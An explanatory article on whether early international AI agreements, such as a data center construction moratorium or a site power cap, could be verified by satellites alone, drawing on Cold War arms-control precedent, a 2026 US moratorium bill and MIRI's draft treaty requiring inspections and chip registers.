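# First-step AI agreements verified by national technical means alone

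## What states can check without entering each other's territory

National technical means of verification (NTM) are the satellites, radars and other sensors a state uses to check, from outside another state's territory, whether that state is keeping an agreement. The term gained legal weight in May 1972, when Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (the ABM Treaty) allowed each side two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with at most 100 launchers at each. A companion Interim Agreement limited offensive missile launchers. Neither agreement gave either side the right to inspect sites inside the other's territory, so each government relied on its own equipment. This was possible because missile sites are large, fixed and slow to build.

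Large AI data centers have the same three properties, which is why some have proposed that states start their AI agreements in the same way. Two governments might agree on a construction moratorium (no new AI data centers, and no expansion of existing ones, for a stated period) or a site power cap (no single site above a stated electrical capacity). Both are coarse limits, meaning that they restrict something large and visible but not what the computers inside are doing. An agreement is remote-only if the parties judge compliance by NTM alone, with no inspectors and no access to chips or records. As of late 2026, no states had publicly adopted a remote-only agreement for AI.

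### Where the phrase comes from

*The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977) traces the term "national technical means" to talks on banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Negotiators in 1961 spoke of "existing means of detection". Perry dates the change in wording to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and says the Soviet side contributed the word "technical". Writing together, the American physicist Garwin and the Soviet physicist Sagdeev credit the ABM Treaty with the important step, because its parties openly accepted this kind of monitoring and banned interference with it.

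The vagueness of the term "national technical means" was useful because, by 1972, the American and Soviet governments had flown reconnaissance satellites for more than a decade and neither discussed them in public. They needed a euphemism, as The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* puts it. *Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance* (Richelson, 2007) documents that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, decided in June 1972 against admitting that the American satellites existed, and that Jimmy Carter finally acknowledged them in a speech on 1 October 1978.

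In practice, the term "national technical means" (NTM) mainly covered photographic satellites, along with radars and electronic listening equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) distinguishes NTM, which operate outside the other country's territory, from inspection teams, observation posts and on-site sensors, which operate inside it. It also notes that the United States and Russia would run their satellites with or without a treaty, because they want the intelligence anyway, whereas inspections exist only where a treaty creates them. This second difference probably matters more for a first agreement, since neither side has to negotiate permission to use NTM.

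The United States and the Soviet Union never settled exactly which kinds of observation were acceptable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists overflight photography among the national technical means of the early 1970s. Perry, however, reports that Soviet negotiators informally cited American U-2 spy-plane flights as an example of espionage. They did not say whether they objected to the planes entering their airspace or to the detail in the photographs, and the American delegation chose not to press them.

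### Why states promise not to interfere

A state that relies on satellites for monitoring needs some assurance that it can continue to use them. Article XII of the ABM Treaty provided this in three paragraphs. Each party agreed to use its NTM in keeping with international law, not to interfere with the other's NTM, and not to use deliberate concealment to defeat this monitoring. Explaining the treaty to Nixon, the Department of State (1972) gave interference with a verification satellite in orbit as an example of what the ban on interference covered. Arms controllers call such a ban a non-interference clause, and they usually combine it with a ban on concealment.

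The clause makes it a breach to jam a sensor or cover a building site, so the observer can complain without first proving what is being hidden. Without the clause, neither act would break the agreement, and the observer would know only that its view was blocked.

The 1972 ban on concealment had an exemption that would be awkward in an AI agreement. It did not require either side to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", and Perry records later American complaints that the Soviets had taken unfair advantage of this. Builders already put AI chips indoors, in halls that can look much like warehouses. A clause copied word for word from 1972 would permit this and prohibit only new kinds of concealment, such as burying a site that would normally stand in the open.

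Drafters would also have to decide which sensors the clause protects. In a March 1972 memorandum quoted in The Space Review, an officer who followed the talks for the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran American spy satellites, speculated that the Soviets might one day challenge satellites or ground stations in third countries, since no agreed statement declared current practice lawful. The same doubt would now extend to commercial satellites, which belong to companies rather than to either party.

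A non-interference clause would also protect the satellites that warn of a missile attack. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, ending its non-interference promise. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) warns that if an early-warning satellite goes blind, analysts could now suspect that an attack is under way. Even while in force, the promise bound only Washington and Moscow, so an AI agreement that included China would need its own clause.

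The 1972 negotiators supplemented remote monitoring with a Standing Consultative Commission, where one party could ask about something puzzling that its satellites had detected. The other could offer an explanation, but the treaty did not require one.

### A wider meaning in the writing on AI

Writers on AI often use the term "national technical means" more loosely. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to catch a state that trains a forbidden AI system or runs a forbidden data center, and sorts them into three categories by whose cooperation they need.

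- **National technical means** need little or none from the suspected state.
- **Access-dependent methods** need its permission. These are inspections of data centers, of chip factories and of the companies that develop AI.
- **Hardware-dependent methods** need rules about the chips themselves, so that a chip reports its location, or sends an alert when someone uses it for unauthorized work.

Wasil and colleagues place five methods under the first heading: remote sensing, energy monitoring, whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence. An engineer might report a hidden site, a bank might flag an odd purchase, or customs data might show more chip imports than a region's known data centers would explain. A government policing an AI agreement would surely want all of this. A non-interference clause can protect satellites, but it is hard to imagine a state promising to leave another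 government's informants alone. Customs records don't cover chips that a country makes itself, as Wasil and colleagues point out, and buyers can hide behind shell companies.

Here NTM has its narrower meaning of remote sensing and other technical monitoring from outside a state's territory. That covers estimates of a site's power use from its heat or visible cooling equipment, but not grid data obtained by espionage or readings from devices placed on the grid inside the country. Wasil and colleagues also include the last two.

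Counting informants and bank records as NTM makes a remote-only agreement look stronger, because almost any limit then seems easier to verify without inspectors. But the added confidence depends on having a source in the right place, and a government can't plan on a whistleblower the way it can plan how often a satellite will pass over a building site.

### Why frontier AI leaves a physical trace

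Training a frontier AI system, one of the most capable of its day, takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. This is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step such as multiplying 1.5 by 2.25. Wasil and colleagues put the training of the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and developers have since exceeded that.

An H100, the Nvidia chip that became the industry's usual point of comparison, performs very roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at best. At 40 percent of that speed, one H100 would need about 800 years to complete a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and 10,000 would need about a month. Developers therefore install chips by the thousand, usually close together because the chips must keep exchanging results. Different sites use different chips, so analysts compare them by converting to H100-equivalents. For example,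 a site with 50,000 chips, each twice as fast as an H100, has 100,000 H100-equivalents.

An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, or roughly twice that including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling. Ten thousand of them therefore need around 14 megawatts (million watts). A gigawatt, or a thousand megawatts, is about the output of a large nuclear reactor and would run some 700,000 H100s on the same rough assumptions. A site of that size needs substations and high-voltage lines, or its own generators, and these stand outdoors.

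Nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat, which the operator has to remove before the chips fail. The chillers, cooling towers and fans that remove it sit on the roof or beside the building. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising because so much heat is difficult to mask. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that a data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly.

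Anyone with a satellite can also watch a data center being built, which takes months. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) found that images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and in Memphis, Tennessee, did not always match commercial announcements about them.

Satellite images reveal little about what is inside a building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers satellites unlikely to distinguish an AI data center from any other kind. It suggests that they may struggle even to distinguish a data center from other industrial buildings, with the cooling equipment perhaps the best clue. A state can also make a data center harder to detect. Wasil and colleagues mention building underground, releasing heat into a large body of water, placing the data center inside a power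 plant, and dividing the chips among several smaller sites. A covert site is an AI data center that a state leaves undeclared or disguises as something else.

This is why remote-only proposals focus on buildings and electrical power. A limit on training FLOP would address people's concerns more directly, but it would be harder to check remotely. Wasil and colleagues think an analyst who knew how much energy a site received could roughly estimate how many operations its chips had performed, but perhaps only well enough to detect large violations. The estimate would also cover all of the site's computing, so it could not distinguish a forbidden training run from ordinary requests by a million customers.

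### A scale of intrusiveness

There are several steps between observing from satellites and monitoring chips, and most require the watched state to give up more than the previous one.

Outside observation asks the least. The state has to leave the satellites alone and refrain from hiding things, and that is all.

If an agreement includes declarations, each state also gives the other a list with details such as where its AI data centers are and how much power each can draw. Nuclear treaties have made heavy use of such lists. The Congressional Research Service counted more than 1,700 exchanges of notifications between the United States and Russia in New START's first 11 months. The other state can check the list against satellite images, and a large site missing from the list is suspicious even before anyone knows what is in it.

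Cooperative measures are steps that a state takes to make itself easier to observe from outside. Declarations are the mildest of these, and others are physical. *Inspections Without Inspectors*, a Federation of American Scientists proposal for nuclear arms control after New START, would have states open the doors of missile silos as a satellite passes over and paint identification codes on mobile launchers. An AI agreement might require operators to leave cooling equipment and substations uncovered. A remote-only agreement can include both declarations and physical measures, as long as states still check compliance by satellite.

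Inspections require a state to let foreigners onto its sites. New START provided for short-notice visits to nuclear bases, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and in those same 11 months the United States made 16 inspections and Russia made 17. For AI, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes visits during construction to check that a data center has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips, and tamper-evident cameras that remain after the visits. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another party's request. Operators would worry about trade secrets, so *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes limiting inspections to the largest clusters of chips. Wasil and colleagues expect that a visit could reveal a forbidden training run only if the chips kept some log of their activity.

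*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides for continuous on-site verification of total chip usage at declared sites. For the facilities most sensitive to national security, it allows more automated checking and less physical access for foreign inspectors. The last two steps, inspection and chip monitoring, could therefore come in either order, since a government might find a sealed meter on its chips easier to tolerate than a foreign official inside its facilities.

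The three categories used by Wasil and colleagues cover the two ends of this scale but not the middle, where much of the room for compromise lies. They do say that promises of non-interference and data exchange, like those in the START nuclear treaties, would make remote sensing more effective.

### The question in dispute

No method detects every violation, and governments have not required one to. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has called a treaty "effectively verifiable" when it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. Adequate verification has the same meaning here.

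The dispute is over whether an AI agreement verified only remotely can meet that standard, and whether states should conclude one that falls somewhat short. Some would start with a moratorium or a power cap that satellites can check, and leave inspectors for later. Others would require on-site inspection from the start, arguing that a limit on buildings leaves unchecked what the chips inside them are doing. Still others would have governments exchange information before setting any limit, so that each side knows what it would be limiting and how the other would measure it.

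## The case for beginning with limits that satellites can check

The main argument for starting with limits that satellites can check is that such limits could take effect sooner. Inspectors can't visit anything until two governments have agreed where they may go, and chips that report their own use still need research. A halt to construction doesn't have to wait for either. The United States and China could stop building large AI data centers, monitor each other with equipment they already have, and keep negotiating the harder terms during the halt.

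The argument has to be pieced together from writers who each make only part of it. Wasil and colleagues call national technical means "a valuable starting point", and they expect that an agreement could restrict the "form, size, quantity, and location" of large computing facilities. But they don't propose an agreement that relies on satellites alone, and they think inspections would give firmer reassurance. The theory comes from political scientists who study arms control in general, two of whom expect efforts to control AI to fail. The closest text to a draft treaty is an American bill written mainly for domestic reasons.

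Verification often delays treaties. Coe and Vaynman (2019) report in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that American and Soviet negotiators were still debating inspections in the last stages of their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, after settling its limits. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to monitor a ban on all nuclear explosions, according to Daley (2026) in *Proving the Negative*. Governments were able to sign a partial ban in 1963, within months of a deadlock over inspections, because they left out underground tests.

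Unlike rules about chips, satellite monitoring would need no such preparation. Wasil and colleagues point out that chip rules would also have to deal with all the advanced chips already in circulation that have no built-in tracking.

### Why access that reassures also exposes

Coe and Vaynman ask why states spend so much on arms when an agreement to spend less would leave both sides better off. They think the usual answer, fear that the other side will cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a state could always prove its honesty by letting the other side look wherever it liked. States refuse because inspectors would see other things too.

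In Iraq, Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programs by 1996. To confirm this, inspectors needed to enter his palaces and question the security office that had concealed the programs. But that office also guarded Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. He obstructed the inspectors, and senior American officials took this as evidence that he had weapons to hide.

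Coe and Vaynman turn this into a model of two states, one that might arm in secret and one that watches. In what they call a closed deal, the watching state uses only its own means. With the symbols slightly simplified, such a deal can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat, where λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the new weapon, G is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than under punishment, and k is the cost of the work. On the left, S is the surplus from the deal, which the cheater could lose. The bracket is the chance of losing it, either because the work succeeds and everyone learns of the weapon, or because the work fails but the other side detects it, with probability τ. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future.

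Suppose, for illustration, that G is 100 and λ is 0.1, leaving out δ and k. The deal needs a surplus of only 11 to hold if the watching state has a 90 percent chance of spotting the work, but about 53 if the chance is 10 percent, and many agreements won't be worth that much.

The model supports coarse limits in one respect. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because cheating would change the balance of power less. A limit on new data centers is more like the limit of a hundred than a total ban, because if each side keeps five gigawatts of data centers running, a hidden 50-megawatt site adds 1 percent to one side's total.

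If a state can't verify an agreement well enough by its own means, the other side can open its territory to inspectors, which raises τ. But what the inspectors learn may also help their government in a war or an arms race. The agreement has to allow enough access to reassure the watching state, but not so much that it is tempted to exploit what it sees. Sometimes no level of access does both, and the two sides can limit only what they can watch from outside.

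For data centers this trade-off could be severe. According to Daley, a monitor checking the size of a training run might learn how fast a country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work, and how a leading company organizes its most valuable process. A satellite photograph of the roof reveals much less, and the other government will take it with or without an agreement.

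The best precedent in Coe and Vaynman's account is the pair of naval treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. They limited the size, total tonnage and gun caliber of large warships without any inspections, and held back naval competition until the mid-1930s. The British Admiralty accepted that small tonnage violations would escape notice, but believed that "large excess would be readily detected". It was relying on spies and newspapers, so the treaties show that states can do without inspectors but not that satellite images are enough.

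The same governments failed to limit military aircraft, partly because a factory making civilian planes could soon make bombers. In a footnote, Coe and Vaynman suggest that the powers might have avoided a similar problem with armies by banning the manufacture of all mechanized vehicles, civilian and military. Any factory making vehicles would then have been in violation, so nobody would have had to tell the two kinds apart, but the civilian economy would have lost those vehicles. Coe and Vaynman add that their model doesn't cover bargains of this kind.

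A halt to all large data centers follows the same logic. An observer wouldn't need to know what the chips were doing, because every large new data center would break the agreement. But the halt would burden ordinary users of computing. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) quotes the Data Center Coalition, an industry group that lists banking, air travel and telehealth among the services that depend on data centers.

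### How far a data center resembles a missile silo

Whether states can avoid that drawback depends on how well an observer can identify what they want to limit. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) sorted 24 kinds of military technology by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, judging by what the technology looks like, how states develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they could convert it. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more an inspector is likely to learn about things other than the technology itself.

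| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreements without inspections |
| **Military and civilian hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe found eight technologies that states had limited without any cooperative monitoring, all of them widely used but easy to recognize. This is only somewhat encouraging for a remote-only agreement, because the eight include machine guns and laser weapons, which a satellite could hardly count. Governments' willingness to sign these limits doesn't show that they could detect cheating.

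In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and asked for inspectors, because Soviet missiles were hard to distinguish from space rockets that used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles sat in buried silos at isolated ranges, while space rockets stood above ground at well-known launch centers. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, which helped make SALT I possible. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the change, while Vaynman and Volpe give most of the credit to the silos.

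That disagreement matters for AI. If better satellites made verification possible, limits on AI might become easier to check as sensors improve. But if verification worked because silos look distinctive, sharper pictures won't help much until AI data centers look different from other large buildings.

Like a missile silo, a large data center is easy to spot and slow to build. But a data center, unlike a silo, has many uses, and its operator can switch from serving customers to training a model by changing what the chips run, without any construction. Chips are also harder to count than missiles, because each silo held one missile, while a hall of a given size can hold few or many chips, of any generation.

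Nuclear plants in the 1960s may be a closer match. Vaynman and Volpe quote an American official who wrote in 1967 that satellites and other unilateral means could often locate a nuclear facility, but what went on inside was "usually impossible to determine without inspection". States accepted inspectors in those plants partly because nuclear technology had few other uses, so a visit revealed little else. AI has many other uses, and Vaynman and Volpe place it among the technologies for which they see almost no hope of agreement. They suggest that states instead limit behavior, such as particular uses of a weapon.

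Their pessimism is about telling military AI from civilian AI. They also left components such as microprocessors out of their data, and studied nothing much like a data center. A clause that treats every large data center alike would avoid that problem, although verifiers would still have to distinguish data centers from other large buildings. Daley thinks large computing clusters sit "uneasily" between missile silos and biotechnology. He favors a weaker agreement in which each side warns the other of very large training runs but neither accepts a cap.

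### A construction moratorium

The details matter more once someone has to write a clause. The wording and numbers in this clause and the next two are only illustrative.

> For 24 months from signature, neither party shall begin building a data center with a capacity above 50 megawatts, or enlarge the buildings, cooling plant or power supply of an existing one above that size.

The observer photographs every known site on the day of signature and afterwards looks for new sites or extensions, either of which would count as a violation. The pictures would show cleared ground, then foundations and a frame, and later a transformer yard and rows of chillers. A violation would therefore be visible long before the site could train anything, which leaves the observer time to complain and, if that fails, to resume its own building. Early on, though, the observer might not be able to tell a data center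 from a warehouse, and might have to wait for the power and cooling equipment before making an accusation.

Half-built sites complicate an agreement. If companies may finish them, they have a reason to break ground before the talks end. If companies must stop, the agreement has to say whether a completed building with no chips in it counts as finished. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) similarly predicts that American state and local pauses will do little to slow projects already under way.

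Governments have ways to carry out a moratorium at home. New York has paused state environmental permits for data centers using at least 50 megawatts, for up to one year. According to Tech Brew's *The data center alarm heard ’round the world*, the governor's office chose that threshold to let smaller data centers serving places like hospitals go ahead. Denmark's grid operator stopped taking large connection requests when about 14 gigawatts of data center projects were waiting. Ireland's experience is less encouraging for efforts to limit computing this way. The country froze new data center connections around Dublin in 2021, but data centers still used 23 percent of its electricity last year.

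Satellite images don't show what happens inside existing data halls. An operator could fill empty rooms or replace old chips with new ones, and the roof would look the same unless the changes required more cooling.

A moratorium also freezes whatever lead one side has. Vaynman and Volpe observe that China seems unwilling to consider arms control until it catches up with the United States, and a government that wants to catch up first has a reason to refuse a freeze. The country in the lead might refuse too, if it expected to pull further ahead.

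### A site power cap at one gigawatt

> Neither party shall allow any data center site to have a power capacity above 1 gigawatt. Data center buildings within 10 kilometers of one another count as one site.

This clause counts the capacity of equipment because satellites can photograph a substation but can't read a site's electricity meter. The observer would estimate how much power the site could use from its outdoor power and cooling equipment. At this scale, the observer is less likely to confuse a data center with another kind of building, because few industrial sites draw a gigawatt and the largest aluminum smelters don't look much like data centers.

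An observer can only estimate whether a site is over the cap. If the estimate could be a quarter too high, a site that appears to have 1.2 gigawatts might really have 0.96 and be within the cap. Adding backup generators to the grid supply would increase the error by counting the same demand twice. The parties could agree in advance how to convert visible equipment into megawatts, so that a site would break the cap if its transformers exceeded a certain total, however much power it actually drew.

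The cap would leave most ordinary data centers alone, so it would cost the economy far less than a moratorium. It would mainly affect the largest projects. According to Tech Brew, Meta announced in July 2026 that its Louisiana site, already under construction, would have 5 gigawatts of capacity instead of the planned 2. A 1-gigawatt cap would limit the site to a fifth of that. Satellite images would probably show no violation for some time, since land cleared for 5 gigawatts isn't yet capacity.

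Satellites can't show how much computing a capped site gets from each megawatt, or whether it works together with other sites. The 10-kilometer rule stops a company from using a fence to split one campus into separate sites. But two 900-megawatt sites 50 kilometers apart would both comply, and satellite images wouldn't show a buried fiber-optic cable between them.

### A ceiling on the number of large sites

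> Neither party shall have more than 20 data center sites with a capacity above 200 megawatts.

A limit of 20 large sites per country would, on its own, allow those sites to be any size. Combined with the 1 GW cap on each site, it would hold each country's large sites to 20 GW in total, much as the naval treaties limited both the size of a ship and a fleet's total tonnage.

A ceiling is harder for an observer to check than a moratorium, because the observer needs the full total instead of only having to notice something new. Missing a single large site at the start would make every later count wrong. An exchange of site lists would help. American companies announce many of their sites, so an American analyst counting Chinese sites probably gets less help than a Chinese analyst counting American ones. Coe and Vaynman found a similar worry in the Cold War, when American officials thought their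 country's openness put it at a disadvantage.

A twenty-first site would be a violation. A government that wanted to replace an old site would have to retire it in a way that satellites could see, perhaps by removing the chillers and transformers, because a site that was merely switched off could restart within days.

This clause does not cover small sites. Five sites of 190 megawatts each total 950 megawatts, nearly as much as a capped one-gigawatt site, but none of them counts toward the ceiling.

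The moratorium is the easiest of these clauses to check but the most burdensome to keep, so it suits a short pause while talks continue. The power cap would be easier to sustain for years. A ceiling probably makes sense only after the two sides have exchanged lists.

### What an American bill shows about drafting

Lawmakers have already tried to define an AI data center in order to stop construction. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House in June. The bill would stop the building and upgrading of AI data centers in the United States until Congress passes laws on AI safety, workers and the effects of data centers, and expressly ends the halt.

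The U.S. Senate text covers buildings and equipment on a single site, or on connected sites, under common ownership or control. Such a site is an AI data center if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also qualifies if it exceeds 20 megawatts and has either server racks that draw a lot of power or liquid cooling for individual components.

| Test in the bill | What an observer outside could tell |
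|---|---|
| Adjacent or connected sites | Mostly visible, apart from buried cables |
| Common ownership or control | Not visible, though company records may show it |
| Capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts | Partly visible from power and cooling equipment, but hard to judge near the threshold |
| 20 kilowatts or more to a single server rack | Not visible |
| Liquid cooling of components | Rarely visible, since the equipment outdoors may look much the same |
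| Developing or running AI models at scale | Not visible |

Power is the only technical test that an observer could apply from outside. But a 30-megawatt site counts only if it also meets the rack or cooling test, and both concern equipment indoors. The use test covers a site of any size but depends on what the chips are doing. A foreign government with only satellites could therefore suspect that the bill covered a site, but could rarely show it.

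Sanders's bill doesn't need to solve this problem, because the energy secretary could issue subpoenas, demand written answers and send inspectors. The bill would also have the secretary publish quarterly reports on each AI data center, including its energy use and heat output. That provision would still be useful in a treaty, because another government could compare the reports with its own satellite images.

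To turn the definition into a clause that can be checked by remote means alone, drafters would have to drop the tests of racks, cooling and use. They would probably also raise the power threshold, since 20 megawatts is enough for only about 14,000 H100s and many ordinary data centers are that large. The resulting clause would cover every big data center, including those unrelated to AI. Coe and Vaynman's footnote describes this tradeoff, in which a ban becomes easier to check because it also covers activities that nobody wanted to stop.

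The bill does affect other countries through export restrictions. It would ban sales of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centers, or for large-scale AI work elsewhere, to any country that lacks laws comparable to those Congress would have to pass before lifting the halt. Noor notes in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that this would include China. But the required laws concern safeguards such as government review of AI products, not construction. A country with such laws could keep buying chips and building data centers, so the bill would not create a mutual moratorium. American officials would also judge compliance by reading foreign laws, which does not require satellites.

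Some of the bill's findings describe something closer to a mutual limit. They record that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

The bill's prospects look poor. At the end of August, LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) listed no Senate action since the bill's referral to the commerce committee in March. The House version had nine Democratic cosponsors when Ocasio-Cortez introduced it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, called for a national moratorium the same week. The general idea has since gained some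 Republican support. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, urged his colleagues in November to pursue a moratorium before they lost their majority. Any bill this Congress doesn't pass will lapse in early January 2027.

Much of the opposition to a moratorium is about China. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, said he would not "help hand the lead in AI to China", the Los Angeles Times reported, and he endorsed the interior secretary's description of a moratorium as a "surrender flag". This objection to the United States stopping unilaterally would be much weaker if China also stopped and Washington could confirm it. Large building sites are among the easier things to see from orbit.

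## The case for requiring inspection and chip accounting from the start

A government that spots a new data center by satellite still doesn't know what the computers inside will be used for. Some writers think this is too little information for even a first agreement. They want to limit the training of more capable AI, which requires counting the chips and checking how their owners use them.

The most detailed text on this side is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published in November 2025. Artificial superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The team thinks nobody yet knows how to build it safely, and that building it too early, anywhere, could cause human extinction.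 The draft agreement would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers solve that problem. The United States and China would lead the coalition enforcing the halt. The version presented at a 2026 conference keeps the same thresholds.

### What the draft would ban

The draft bans training any new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. For a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the developer must first report the code, the data and an estimate of the run's size. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. Developers need no permission for runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

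The ceiling is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and MIRI's team counted 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10<sup>24</sup>. People could keep using those models but could retrain them with at most 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

The draft sets its ceiling so low partly because better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. MIRI's team cites an estimate that the requirement has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP now would take only 10<sup>24</sup> in a little over four years. The draft therefore also bans or supervises research that would make training general-purpose AI much more efficient. The two governments would check this by interviewing researchers and placing auditors in some organizations; satellites would be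 little help.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors need to know where the chips are before they can enforce a limit on training. Each party would have 120 days to find every cluster on its territory that exceeds the computing power of 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centers could usually stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

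Each party would also submit a register listing its chips by location, type and, where possible, serial number. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chip. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials had overseen their destruction.

The figure of 16 comes from the training thresholds. MIRI's team assumes that the chips run at half their top speed, in a low-precision number format that roughly doubles an H100's speed. At that rate, 16 H100s would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week and 10<sup>24</sup> in two years. Someone with 16 undeclared H100s could therefore pass the lower threshold without permission but would find the upper one impractical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists.

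Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data center. The MIRI draft relies on the small number of companies involved. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips that go into AI hardware, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. Inspectors would also have to cover China's emerging supply chain. Taiwan's unusual status is another complication. MIRI's team suggests that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

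Tracking only new chips would be easier, but it would leave existing chips outside the system, including those that buyers obtained illegally. MIRI's team thinks smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

### What inspectors would do inside

Once inspectors had found the chips, they would need to confirm that nobody was using them for forbidden training. Under the draft, a technical body would choose the methods, which could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, monitoring features in the chips, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun some of an operator's declared work to see whether the results matched. If none of these methods gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

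Some of these checks could be fairly simple. With the algorithms of 2025, training required chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model did. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables between chips, which would let an operator serve customers but make large training runs impractical. The inspectors would have to be in the building to check which cables the operator had installed.

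The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers a less intrusive model. For 13 years, it allowed inspectors to wait outside certain former missile plants, but not enter them, and to weigh or sometimes x-ray large vehicles as they left. Inspectors at a data center might similarly measure electricity, heat and network traffic from the perimeter. MIRI's team thinks these measurements would provide some clues, but that reasonable assurance would probably require some combination of cameras, features on the chips and people inside.

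MIRI's team also points out that the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every American commercial nuclear plant. This shows that a company can operate with government officials permanently on site. But those inspectors work for the company's own government, and inspectors from a rival government would be much harder to accept.

### Visits to suspected sites

Resident inspectors can't watch a site that nobody has declared, so the draft also provides for challenge inspections, modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A party with credible information about a suspected site can ask for a visit. If the coalition's Executive Council approves, the host country must grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. A country would receive at most 20 such visits a year, unless the council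 changed the number.

The Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China, and it would approve inspections only by consensus. Either government could therefore block a visit to its own territory. If the United States asked to inspect a suspicious building in Inner Mongolia, for example, China would have to agree at the time. Each government would also have to approve the members of any team inspecting its territory.

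*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* shares most of its text with the MIRI draft but differs on this point. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty's council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a majority can order an inspection, so the United States or China could be outvoted. That makes the inspections more credible but probably also makes either government less likely to sign.

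Inspections would still have some value if a government could veto them, because using the veto would draw attention. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that other states could presume a violation when a government refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear nonproliferation. But that presumption can be wrong, as it was about Saddam Hussein's Iraq.

### Where satellites enter the draft

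Article X of the MIRI draft borrows the ABM Treaty's wording on national technical means, including its bans on interference and deliberate concealment. It omits the 1972 treaty's exemption for current construction practices, so a government could not justify a hidden data center by saying that it followed its usual construction practices.

Its definition of NTM also covers "cyber" and "signals" capabilities, not just satellites. Read literally, the promise not to interfere might protect some of the other side's hacking. The clause covers only methods consistent with international law, but governments disagree about what that law permits in cyberspace, so negotiators would probably have to narrow the definition.

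MIRI's team says that, for superintelligence, NTM "would not be sufficient for detecting all dangerous violations." It expects that a state could, for example, hide a project inside a military facility that foreign intelligence might not reach. The draft therefore adds protection and asylum for whistleblowers, as well as the challenge inspections.

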